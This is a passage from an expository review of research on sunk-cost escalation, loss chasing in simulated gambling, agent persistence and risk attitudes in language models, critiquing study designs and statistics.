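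Two variants of the prompt could show whether the executive's personal stake or past support for the division explains the result. One would keep the options, the divorce and the college fees but make the executive a newcomer who had never backed the division. If the newcomer still gave the division 69 percent, the stake would explain the result. The other would keep the twenty years of support and remove every personal stake. If the executive still gave the division 69 percent, the character would be showing a sunk-cost effect or, more loosely, loyalty.

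Barkett and colleagues conclude that escalation in language models depends on social and organizational context and is not inherent. The model's answers did change greatly from study to study, but the first and fourth studies also differ in the number of stages, the sum at stake, the standard of comparison and the instruction, which mentioned future earnings in one and sunk costs in the other. Showing that a sunk-cost effect depends on context requires measuring it in at least two contexts, and none of the four studies could measure it because none varied what the company had already spent.

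### What would count as a sunk-cost disposition

In the example of the half-built plant that needs another $40 million, the experimenter should change only the amount already spent, from nothing to $60 million, and describe the plant's future costs and income identically each time. The sunk-cost effect is *C*(60) − *C*(0), where *C*(60) is the share of runs in which the model finishes the plant when $60 million has been spent, and *C*(0) is the share when nothing has been spent.

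Varying the plant's income measures the effect in dollars. An agent that ignores past spending and cares only about expected profit finishes the plant whenever it will bring in more than $40 million. If the minimum income at which a model finishes the plant is $40 million when nothing has been spent, but $34 million after $60 million has been spent, the past spending has led it to accept a loss of up to $6 million.

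The prompt has to state the project's prospects because past spending is often good evidence about the future. A firm that has spent $60 million on a plant may know something about its market, and a project that has received more money is often closer to completion. A model that draws these inferences from the amount spent is not making an error.

The prompt should also give the model no role, so that the effect cannot come from playing an embattled executive. To count as a disposition, the effect should then persist when the topic changes from factories to, say, software or research.

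### Tests with the prospects stated

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) comes closest to meeting this standard. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, stories about projects with poor prospects that would be more cost-effective to abandon. Half the prompts included a sentence about prior investment. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the psychological experiment, whether the story came from a textbook or was a new one about invented projects, and whether the model had an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none.

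The added sentence had no measurable effect. The difference in the rate of continuing was zero in nine of the twelve combinations and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, with 160 trials in each. The human difference, which Bose takes from earlier studies, is about 35 points.

When Bose told the same model that it was in a framing study, the gap between its gain and loss answers in the classic problem rose from 2 to 62 points. But the model did not show the sunk-cost effect even when the effect's name appeared in the prompt. If the model were simply acting out any experiment it recognized, naming the experiment should have produced both effects.

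The absence of an effect may be due more to the stories than to the model. Each story stated that abandoning the project was the better choice, so the model seems to have abandoned it nearly every time, and a mild tendency to continue would not have shown up. The framing studies suggest that reasoning models are more easily influenced when arithmetic does not settle the choice, so a stricter test would make the two options nearly equal. Bose also tested only one model, on one textbook scenario and one invented scenario.

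There is less evidence from other models. Bose cites Pagliaro's 2026 study of eleven biases in eight models, in which sunk-cost effects were weak to negligible. *CogBias* includes sunk-cost questions but pools them with questions on anchoring, base rates and the status quo, so its average shifts of 2.7 to 7.7 points cannot be attributed to any one bias.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measures persistence with a game that has no business story. Players fill fishing nets by accepting offers of three kinds of sea animal, and researchers designed the game to study how people stick with goals they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, while other models ranged from extremely low to extremely high persistence. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, switched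 goals unusually often, perhaps partly because it often failed to name an available option. These differences suggest that shared human writing does not determine how persistent a model is.

### Agents that spend their own steps

An agent is a model that works through a task using tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and each use takes up part of its budget. *R³-Bench* (2026) includes a case in which an agent running DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions to divide among six programming problems. It used all ten on one problem, taking five to write a program, three to repair errors, one to get the program to compile and one to test it. The program was wrong, and the agent scored 0 out of 6. The best allocation would have solved four problems with eight actions.

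This looks like escalation, but each repair might have seemed the last one needed. To check, an experimenter could give a second agent the broken program and the same number of remaining actions, but no record of the earlier work. If that agent also kept repairing, the cause would be a poor estimate of the remaining work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes a related distinction for coding agents. An agent is over-persistent if it continues after gathering enough evidence that something outside its control blocks the repair, and it gives up prematurely if it stops before then. Both errors need to be counted because an agent that always quit would never be over-persistent.

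Xiao and Yu ran a controlled version in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), with models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Agents answered questions by searching small collections of documents about fictional people and organizations. For example, one question was which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer, while another trail, through the organizing committee, is a dead end.

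Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu added to its history a record of ten searches along the useless trail. In control runs, they added ten searches on irrelevant topics, in the same format and of nearly the same length. Every agent then had twelve tool calls left, so the earlier searches did not reduce its budget. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as switching if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the useful trail.

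In another version, the agent did the wasted work itself. The software steered the agent's first five searches towards the useless trail and then returned normal results. The table shows how much the useless record reduced switching compared with the irrelevant one, and the results when the agents did the work themselves.

| Model | Fall in switching (points) | Agent's own work: runs that reached a normal search | Of those, share that switched |
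|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 83.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 58.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 21.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 24.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 12.5% | 96.0% |

Eight of the nine models switched less after the useless record, and the newer Claude models were no more resistant to this effect than the older ones. With the irrelevant record, every model except Qwen3-Next switched in all runs.

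The design holds the agent's budget and the available documents constant, but not what the agent believes about them. The useless record contains names and leads that look relevant to the question, and nothing in it states that they go nowhere. An agent may follow those leads because they seem promising, not because it has already spent ten searches. Qwen3-Next's results support this explanation, since most of its drop had already appeared after two useless searches, when it had wasted little effort.

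Xiao and Yu also told agents that identical earlier work was either their own or notes from a previous assistant. If agents persisted to justify their own effort, as Staw's students are thought to have done, they should switch less when told the work was theirs. No model showed a reliable difference. The largest gap, 8 points in Qwen3-Next, was in the opposite direction, with less switching after the other assistant's notes. The first study by Barkett and colleagues also found that past responsibility did not increase commitment.

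The runs in which agents did the wasted work themselves are closest to real spending, and most agents that went on to a normal search changed direction. But these runs had no control, and many agents stopped before the normal search, including those in seven of every eight Qwen3-Next runs. A clean test would tell all agents that the trail is useless and vary only how many calls they had already spent on it. Any remaining reluctance to switch would then be hard to attribute to a mistaken belief about the trail.

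## Repeated gambling with feedback

A search agent may stick with a useless trail because its leads look promising, but losses on a slot machine give a player no reason to continue. If the odds stay the same, earlier losses have no effect on the next spin, and for a player who doesn't know the odds, a run of losses is a reason to leave. Repeated gambling also makes loss chasing possible, since a player has to lose one bet before raising the next.

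### A slot machine with a built-in loss

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and 2025 play a simulated slot machine. A model started with $100 and chose in each round whether to bet or stop. Each spin had a 30 percent chance of paying three times the bet, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average, and never betting maximized expected value.

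Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its own bet of $5 or more. The prompt could also include any combination of five extra lines. One asked the model to set its own target, one asked it to maximize its reward, one hinted at a hidden pattern, one stated the payout, and one stated the chance of winning.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Average rounds, free bets | Average bet, free bets |
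|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 7.7 | $23.80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | $10.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | $17.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | $23.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | $44.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 | $20.00 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bet size than when bets were fixed. Part of the difference is mechanical. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the models averaged between 1.8 and 9 rounds with fixed bets.

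The models also went broke in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B made modest bets for almost 30 rounds, staking about $570 per game and losing about $60, close to the 10% of stakes that the machine keeps. Gemini 2.5 Flash bet heavily and briefly, and it lost everything on a large first bet in 320 of its 769 bankrupt games. A player who loses everything on the first spin had no earlier loss to chase, so bankruptcy is a poor measure of loss chasing.

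### Measuring loss chasing

Lee and colleagues therefore scored loss chasing separately. Let *r*ₜ be the bet in round *t* divided by the balance at that point. For every losing round that the model followed with another bet, they calculated

max(0, (*r*ₜ₊₁ − *r*ₜ) / *r*ₜ)

and averaged the results. Suppose a model bets $10 from $100, loses, and then bets $18 from $90. The share staked has gone from 0.10 to 0.20, so this round contributes (0.20 − 0.10)/0.10 = 1, a rise of 100 percent. A repeated $10 bet contributes 0.11, and a cut to $5 contributes 0.

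After a single loss, the share of their balance that models staked rose by an average of 58 percent when they chose the bet size and 10 percent when it was fixed. The 10 percent rise occurred because a fixed bet is a larger share of a smaller balance, so most of the 58 percent rise came from the models' choices.

Not all of this rise was a reaction to losing. The formula counts every fall as zero, so random variation also raises the score. A player who picked at random each round between staking 10 and 20 percent of the balance would double the share in one case out of four, for an average rise of 25 percent. The models' shares rose by 28 percent after a single win, which suggests that some of the rise after losses was random variation or a general drift towards larger bets. The difference between 58 and 28 percent is better evidence of loss chasing, but part of it arises because the same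 bet is a larger share of the balance after a loss than after a win. Lee and colleagues treat the score as a measure of risk exposure after a loss.

The models' written reasoning gives some support for this. When they could choose their bets, five of the six models used more phrases about recovering money or winning it back after losses, an increase of 5 to 18 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned in one game that "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses". But counting phrases doesn't show whether a model endorses an idea. Lee and colleagues list one reply from GPT-4.1 mini as an example of loss-recovery language, but it mentions the temptation to bet more after three losses and then warns that doing so could use up the money.

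### Targets that move

The second experiment was an investment game. In each round a model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles that lost money on average. In the version for the open models, the mildest gamble paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, the middle one 3.6 times a quarter of the time, and the riskiest 9 times a tenth of the time. All three returned an average of 90 cents per dollar, so the riskiest had no higher expected return than the others.

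When the prompt asked the model to set its own target, about 36 percent of games ended in bankruptcy, compared with about 19 percent otherwise. Telling the model to maximize the reward made no difference. The doubling came from the four commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, where bankruptcy rose from 16 to 50 percent, and GPT-4.1 mini, where it rose from 6 to 33 percent. Bankruptcy rose only from 7 to 11 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed for Gemma 2 9B.

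A target can make large bets sensible. Suppose a player with $100 at the slot machine wants to reach $300. Staking everything on one spin succeeds 30 percent of the time. Betting $10 at a time succeeds only about 8 percent of the time, because the player bets far more money in total and the machine keeps a tenth of it on average. A model trying to reach its target should therefore make large bets and will often go broke. This behavior would not by itself mean that its preferences are inconsistent. As with the characters in Dubedy's slot-machine study, much of the target's effect may come from the model obeying the prompt.

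The goal instruction does not explain why the models kept changing their targets. Counting only targets stated outright, the models raised their targets in 25 to 37 percent of games with this instruction. A player who raises the target whenever they get close to it never reaches a point to stop. However, the prompt showed the previous target again in each round, which may have encouraged the models to revise it.

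### Which freedom leads to bankruptcy

Free betting let the models choose their bets and also bet more, and either could cause more bankruptcies. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet for both groups. In one group every bet equalled the maximum, and in the other the model could bet any amount up to it. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with all five extra lines in the prompt. Averaged over the three models, free betting raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 percentage points with a $10 maximum, 37 with $30, 22 with $50 and 45 with $70.

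A forced bet of $70 is unattractive, however, and in many fixed-bet games the model never bet. GPT-4o mini bet in only 36 percent of its games when the bet was fixed at $70, but in every game when it could choose the amount. Gemini is the better comparison because it bet in all 50 of its games under both rules. It went bankrupt in 20 percent of fixed-bet games and 62 percent of free-bet games, even though its average free bet was smaller ($48 against $64.50). It played twice as many rounds when it could choose, and so staked more in total. When Lee and colleagues compared bankruptcy rates at the same total staked, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. Within the first $100 staked, for instance, Gemini went bankrupt in 12 percent of fixed-bet games and 26 percent of free-bet games.

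A four-step test on Llama 3.1 8B added one freedom at a time.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software sets a $70 bet every round | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| The model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

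Letting the model choose its bet once barely changed how often it went bankrupt, and raising the maximum bet also had little effect. Bankruptcy rose sharply when the model could change its bet after seeing the result. Under the $70 rule, a player who had lost once had $30 left and had to bet all of it to continue, so stopping was easy. Continuing is much easier for a player who can bet $5 instead.

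Lee and colleagues conclude that the losses come from the decision to bet again after losing, and the numbers are consistent with this. But betting again is persistence, and it becomes loss chasing only if the share staked rises. Persistence alone can ruin a player here. Someone who bet $30 every time, or whatever was left, would lose the whole $100 in the first four spins about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24), and more often over sixteen rounds. In Llama's main slot-machine games, the share staked did rise as play went on. Its rank correlation with the round number averaged 0.44 with free bets and 0.11 with fixed bets. So Llama probably did both, but the four-step test doesn't show how many bankruptcies each habit caused.

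### How much the prompt accounts for

To test whether the models were copying a pattern in the prompt, Lee and colleagues added an example game in which the player either bet cautiously or raised the bets as play went on. They compared bankruptcies after the two examples, in 100 games each, for the three commercial models with fixed and with free bets. The escalating example reliably raised bankruptcy in only one of the six comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash with free bets, where the rate was 21 percent after the cautious example and 52 percent after the escalating one. In a separate run with the same $70 maximum and no example, Gemini went bankrupt in 32 percent of games.

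The count of one in six makes the test look more thorough than it was, because only three of the six pairs could show the effect. In the other three, the model's bet was fixed, so it could not copy a player who raised bets. In two of the three remaining pairs, the GPT models almost never went bankrupt after either example, so there was little gambling for an example to change. Gemini's result is also flawed, because both examples recorded the balance after a win as one stake too high. A winning $40 bet, for instance, added $120 instead of $80. Read literally, the examples describe a machine that pays four times the stake, which would be profitable with a 30 percent chance of winning. The error was larger in the escalating example, where the winning bet was $40, than in the cautious one, where it was $20.

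The results for Llama 3.1 8B are the most useful evidence against copying. With free bets, the model went bankrupt in 81.5 percent of games after the cautious example and 82 percent after the escalating one, almost the same as with no example.

The control therefore makes it unlikely that copying a demonstration explains the behaviour of most of these models. It does not rule out that a model was extending a rising series of its own bets, because every prompt also listed its earlier bets. It also does not address patterns learned in training. Every slot-machine prompt was set in a casino, and a model trained on many gamblers' stories may continue one without an example in the prompt. Lee and colleagues' statement that imitation explains little of the gap is therefore true only of imitating examples in the prompt.

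The casino setting may encourage reckless play. In the investment game, whose prompt doesn't mention a casino, free betting mostly made games last longer at a given maximum instead of sharply raising bankruptcy. But the games' different rules could also explain this, since the investment game includes an option that returns the money and ends play.

Other parts of the prompt changed the results a great deal. In pooled results from four models with free bets, 11.5 percent of games ended in bankruptcy when the prompt had none of the five extra lines, and 59 percent when it had all five. Prompts that stated both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates only 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of extra lines.

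Explicitly telling the models that the game loses money and that stopping at once is best had a much larger effect. With free bets and a $70 maximum, it cut bankruptcy from 32 to 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15 percent to zero for Gemma 2 9B, and from 82 to 47 percent for Llama. The two GPT models had no bankruptcies in this test with or without the statement. Most of the models, then, did not gamble heavily under every prompt. Llama comes closer to the disposition view, since it kept gambling heavily after a cautious example and gambled less, but did not stop, when told that stopping at once was best. However, it is a small model from 2024 and may just be bad at acting on such advice.

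### Reading and changing the bet inside the network

Lee and colleagues also recorded the activations of the two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, at each decision in the slot machine, the investment game and a roulette-style wheel. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to convert them into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and tried to predict the models' betting from 200 of those features.

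On the slot machine, the features explained 17 percent of the variation in the share staked for Gemma and 11 percent for Llama, after removing the effect of the balance and the round number. For loss chasing, they explained 6 percent for Gemma and 11 percent for Llama. These signals are weak, but the activations did add some information beyond the record of the game. For Gemma's share staked, the game record alone explained 14 percent of the variation, and the record and features together explained 20 percent.

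Predictors of risky play did not carry over between games. A formula that predicted Gemma's risky play in one game did worse in another than guessing the average every time. For each game, Lee and colleagues also fitted the direction in the activations that best separated runs ending in bankruptcy from runs where the model stopped. The directions from different games were nearly perpendicular. The three games showed some sign of a shared component, but on Gemma it performed no better than a random direction after controlling for the balance. On Llama it performed slightly better than random.

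To test whether the activations controlled the bets as well as predicting them, Lee and colleagues changed the activations while the model was playing. They computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activations in rounds where it bet cautiously from its average in rounds where it bet boldly, given its balance and round number. Adding this direction across six layers made both models bet a larger share. Removing it lowered the average share from 6.6 to 2.8 percent on Gemma and from 21.1 to 15.9 percent on Llama. On Gemma, adding it had a somewhat larger effect after a loss than after a win. Adding the direction used to predict the bet from the sparse features had no effect.

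They conclude that reading risk and setting the stake use different directions, but one of their own checks weakens this. When they fitted the same kind of prediction to the raw activations instead of the sparse features, adding the resulting direction did change Gemma's bets, from 3 percent of the balance at a low dose to 21 percent at the highest, though they did not compare this with random directions. The sparse-feature direction may therefore have failed to change the bets because of the sparse autoencoder, not because the network separates the two processes.

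Lee and colleagues' results suggest that Gemma may have a fairly general habit about the size of its bets, but not a general taste for risk. The directions for how much to stake, as opposed to which gamble to pick, pointed roughly the same way in all three games. But the direction that raised slot-machine bets made Gemma choose the risky gambles in the investment game less often, whereas a shared appetite for risk should have had the opposite effect. A direction distilled from all three games lowered slot-machine bets and raised risky choices in the investment game. Lee and colleagues predicted in advance the effects of ten combinations of direction and game, and seven came out as predicted, one short of the eight they had set as a pass. They based these predictions on the angles between the directions, and some of the correct ones were the opposite of what a shared appetite would produce.

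On Llama, directions built from the investment game and the wheel moved the model's play on those games the wrong way.

Imitation could also produce a direction that changes the bet, so finding one does not show where the habit came from. Andreas steered his toy network towards one type of author in much the same way, and that network had learned all its authors by imitation. A network that had learned to track how recklessly a gambler in a story bets would probably also contain a direction that makes the gambler more reckless. A direction's failure to transfer between games is more informative, because the broad disposition view predicts that the same control will work in every game.

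### Similar totals from a different process

Lee and colleagues compared the models with clinical descriptions of problem gambling, not with people playing the same machine. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared models with people directly by giving the same four tasks to 110 people, GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each player chose between two options 100 times without knowing the odds. After every choice, the player saw what both options had paid.

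In one task, option A always paid 0, and option B paid 1 point 90 percent of the time and lost 10 points the rest of the time, for an average of −0.1. In another, B lost 1 point 90 percent of the time and gained 10 points the rest of the time, for an average of +0.1. The table shows how often players chose B. Horowitz and Plonsky ran each model both with the history left in the conversation and with the history listed again in full in every prompt.

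| Task | People | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: usually +1, rarely −10 | 71% | 82–90% | 74–85% |
| B: usually −1, rarely +10 | 28% | 33–49% | 14–16% |

The models' overall choices resembled people's. Both favoured the option with the lower average payoff, as though they gave the rare event little weight. The overweighting of rare events in prospect theory applies to people who read the odds instead of learning them from experience.

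The models and people reacted differently to losses from one trial to the next. After a 10-point loss, the models avoided B on the next trial and then went back to it almost at once. People were least affected by the loss three trials later, and then became more wary of B as more trials passed. People who had chosen A were also more likely to switch to B after seeing it lose 10 points (58 percent) than after seeing it gain a point (48 percent). Other experiments have found this odd reaction too, but none of the models showed it.

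A simple rule, picking whichever option paid more on the previous trial, matched 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices and 67 percent of people's, averaged over all four tasks. B wins 90 percent of the time in the first task and 10 percent in the second, so the rule picks B at about those rates, which would look like strong underweighting of rare events. The models relied heavily on the latest result even when every prompt listed the full history, from which they could have worked out the averages.

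This is a problem for the simple imitation account. A model that had learned to imitate people's choices in such experiments should reproduce the order of those choices as well as the totals. A model could instead have learned the published summary that people underweight rare events they have experienced, which doesn't include the wavelike pattern. Reliance on the latest result is more like a disposition, since it appeared in all the tasks, but it is a disposition about learning that people only partly share. This reliance could also be another explanation for some of Lee and colleagues' results, if a model that has just won treats the machine as a good one.

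*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared people with five models on a task where players draw cards from several decks and learn which decks lose money in the long run. The models found the better decks earlier than people did, but they spread their choices among the decks quite differently, and most of the models reacted more strongly to losses.

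### Newer models

Lee and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or 2025, and Horowitz and Plonsky tested two from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment on the leading models of 2026. The nearest studies use different games.

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) tests OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 on a series of choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. The newer models took more gambles and weighed losses less heavily than gains, and their choices varied less from run to run than people's do. The newest model tested is from 2025, so the trend does not cover current models.

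Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six more recent models play no-limit Texas Hold'em poker and measured how often each entered a hand, meaning it chose to put money in. At tables where all six players were copies of one model, GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered between 18 and 23 percent. When different models played each other, GPT-5.4 entered more hands, Gemini 3.1 Pro entered fewer, and the other four showed no clear change. The models' ordering by how often they entered hands stayed the same, which is some evidence for stable dispositions that differ between models, at least within poker.

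Rong and colleagues also gave one player fewer chips. Most models became more cautious with the smaller stack, the opposite of what a desperate gambler would do. But the researchers had taken the chips away before play, so the model, like Dubedy's poor character, had no losses to win back. Repeating the test after the model had lost chips in earlier hands would make it much more like Lee and colleagues' experiment.

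In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), models bet on football matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They had years of match data and could write and run their own forecasting programs. Every model lost money on average over five runs. GPT-5.4 did best, losing 8 percent on average, and several models lost everything in some runs. The models had to bet at least once every match day, though they could bet pennies, so the experiment could not show whether they would have stopped betting if allowed.

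The benchmark is named after the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. For a bet that wins with probability *p* and pays *b* dollars of profit per dollar staked, a Kelly bettor stakes the share (*bp* − (1 − *p*))/*b* of their money, which makes it grow fastest in the long run. Lee and colleagues' slot machine has *p* = 0.3 and *b* = 2, so the share is (0.6 − 0.7)/2 = −0.05, and a Kelly bettor would not bet. When a bet is worth making, a Kelly bettor stakes the same share after a loss as before it, and therefore fewer dollars, so the loss-chasing score is zero.

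Grady and colleagues found that models failed to change strategies that were doing badly. They do not separate losses caused by poor forecasts from losses caused by oversized bets, and the bookmakers' margin of about 5 percent would have made it hard to profit even from good forecasts. An agent that went broke may have chased its losses, or it may have relied on a bad forecast from the start. Telling these apart would require measuring the share staked in each round, as Lee and colleagues did, while holding the forecast fixed.

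## Measuring one model across tasks, menus and retraining

Poker results show which models bet boldly, but not whether the same models would invest boldly or send a sick patient home. The disposition view predicts that a model more cautious than others in one task will also be more cautious in the rest. Testing this requires giving the same models several different kinds of task and measuring their choices on a common scale.

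### Perceived risk and action

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave three tasks to six models and 100 people. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Grok 4. In one task, participants flew a drone across a grid in a wind they could not see. In another, they watched a simulated patient's vital signs change and assigned one of five urgency levels. In the third, they studied 60 past price changes for three assets and divided money among them.

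A model may act recklessly because it doesn't see the danger or because it sees the danger and accepts it. To distinguish these, Sun and colleagues asked for a risk rating from 0 to 100 as well as an action. They sorted the actions in each task into five steps, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve showing the average step at each rating. If two models both rate a market at 70 and one puts far more money in the most volatile asset, that model is more willing to take risks. The average height of the curve across all ratings is the model's risk attitude, on a scale from 1 to 5.

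The method assumes that all models use the rating scale in the same way. Suppose two models would divide their money identically in any given market, but the first rates every market 30 points more dangerous than the second does. A market that the first model rates 50 is then calmer than one that the second rates 50, so the first invests more at that rating and looks bolder, although they act alike. A habit of giving high ratings could also carry over from markets to patients and produce a consistent order of models across tasks. Comparing the models' actions on identical patients and markets, without the ratings, would rule this out.

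The drone task has two further problems. Players rated the danger after the flight, so the rating could reflect crashes that their own moves had caused. The measure of caution was the ratio of moves up or down to moves towards the goal while the wind was blowing. But the wind pushed the drone only along the line between start and goal, so moving up or down could not counteract it. These moves may reflect how a model steers around walls more than its caution.

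### The order of the six models

Sun and colleagues first checked whether the models answered consistently, running each of three conditions per task 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost identical ratings every time, and when its ratings were similar it chose the same step in 99.7 percent of runs. Grok 4 chose the same step in 80 percent. Qwen3 Max's drone ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation equal to about half their average, but it always chose the same step when its ratings were similar.

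They then ranked the models in each task, using 100 new trials per model with varied conditions. In both triage and investing, the order from most cautious to boldest was Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. In the drone task, Grok 4 moved from most cautious to boldest, while the other five models stayed in the same order.

Sun and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. The correlation between triage and investing is 1. Between the drone task and either of the others, Grok 4's order reverses relative to all five other models, so 10 of the 15 pairs keep their order and 5 reverse. The correlation is therefore (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33, which is not statistically significant. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement across all three tasks only when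 they leave out Grok 4.

They excluded Grok 4 after seeing the results, but the other five models' rankings are unlikely to agree across the three tasks by luck. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so three random rankings have a 1 in 14,400 chance of all matching. Allowing for the choice of which model to drop raises this to about 1 in 2,400. The exclusion matters more for predicting how a model will behave in a new task. Grok 4's results in triage and investing suggested it would be the most cautious drone pilot, but it was the boldest.

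Knowing that models keep the same order across tasks also doesn't help much in predicting what any one of them will do. If every model took more risk with money than with patients, the order could stay the same even though every model's attitude had changed with the subject. Sun and colleagues also measured how sharply each model's actions change as its risk rating rises, and the order of the models on that measure did not hold across tasks.

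The study used one wording per task and assigned every model the role of a drone pilot in one task and an investment analyst in another. It therefore tests a change of task but not of wording, and it can't show how the same model would handle the same portfolio in a different role.

The models fell in a narrow band near the middle of the human range, which ran from very cautious to very aggressive. Sun and colleagues attribute this to post-training that averages over many human raters, though they did not test the idea. Sample size could also contribute, since a sample of six usually spans a narrower range than a sample of a hundred. People also had at most 15 minutes per task, so their curves probably rest on fewer choices than the models' 100 trials, which would make the estimates noisier and more spread out.

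### Reading the scores behind one letter as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used one kind of choice and varied the menu. They asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open models, to choose between two portfolios and reply with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected annual return, such as 12 percent, and a standard deviation, such as 20 percent, which measures how widely the return varies.

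Before a network produces a token, it computes a score for every possible token. The software raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The odds of "A" against "B" therefore depend only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the odds are even, and if A's score is 1 higher, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favor of A.

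Economists have long used the same formula for people. In the model Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, each option has a utility plus a random amount, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the random amount follows one particular distribution, the formula for the choice probabilities is the same as in a language model. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the model's scores as utilities. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from many choices, but an open model's scores can be read directly. For the five commercial models, Buchanan and Foster mostly asked each question 20 times or more and inferred the utilities from the answers.

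This correspondence would hold even for a network with random parameters, because any set of probabilities for one prompt can be written as utilities. It is therefore not evidence that a model has preferences. The scores behave like utilities only if the gap between two portfolios' scores stays the same when the rest of the prompt changes, and Buchanan and Foster designed several tests of this.

They also estimated each model's risk attitude by fitting the utility function

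*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent and σ the standard deviation. A model with β = 0 cares only about expected return, and a higher β means more risk aversion. Consider a portfolio with a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and another with 14 percent and 35. With β = 0.0031, the lowest estimate among the twelve models, their utilities are 7.5 and 9.6, so the model takes the riskier one. With β = 0.0114, the highest, they are 6.1 and −2.2, and it takes the safer one.

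### Identical options and useless ones

All twelve models favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and less risk in every such comparison. They were also largely transitive, which means that a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The share of such triples that fitted ranged from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.000 for four models. (Buchanan and Foster's discussion gives 0.957 as the lowest, which overlooks Haiku.)

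The models did much worse when both options were the same portfolio. The score is 1 if a model gives each letter half the probability, as it would with no bias towards a letter or position, and 0 if it puts all the probability on one letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.836.

Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence because either letter leads to the same portfolio, but the results in their appendix contradict that claim. They gave seven open models pairs of different portfolios twice, swapping the positions the second time, and counted how often the model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, but it happened in 14 percent of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 percent of pairs designed to be about equally attractive.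 For the 14 percent, an investor asking the model to choose would get a different portfolio depending on which came first.

The high transitivity scores do not count these reversals, because Buchanan and Foster averaged out the effect of position before testing for transitivity. Qwen 3 14B, for example, gives the first option an average bonus of about 1.4 points of score. If X scores 0.5 above Y without the bonus, X wins by 1.9 when it comes first, and Y wins by 0.9 when it comes first. The model picks whichever option comes first, yet averaging the two orders gives a steady preference for X. The near-perfect scores measure that underlying preference, and the choices a user would see are less orderly.

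In another test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should not affect the odds between the original two. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they changed threefold, for example from 2:1 to 6:1. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the added portfolio often shifted how strongly a model favoured one of the original two over the other.

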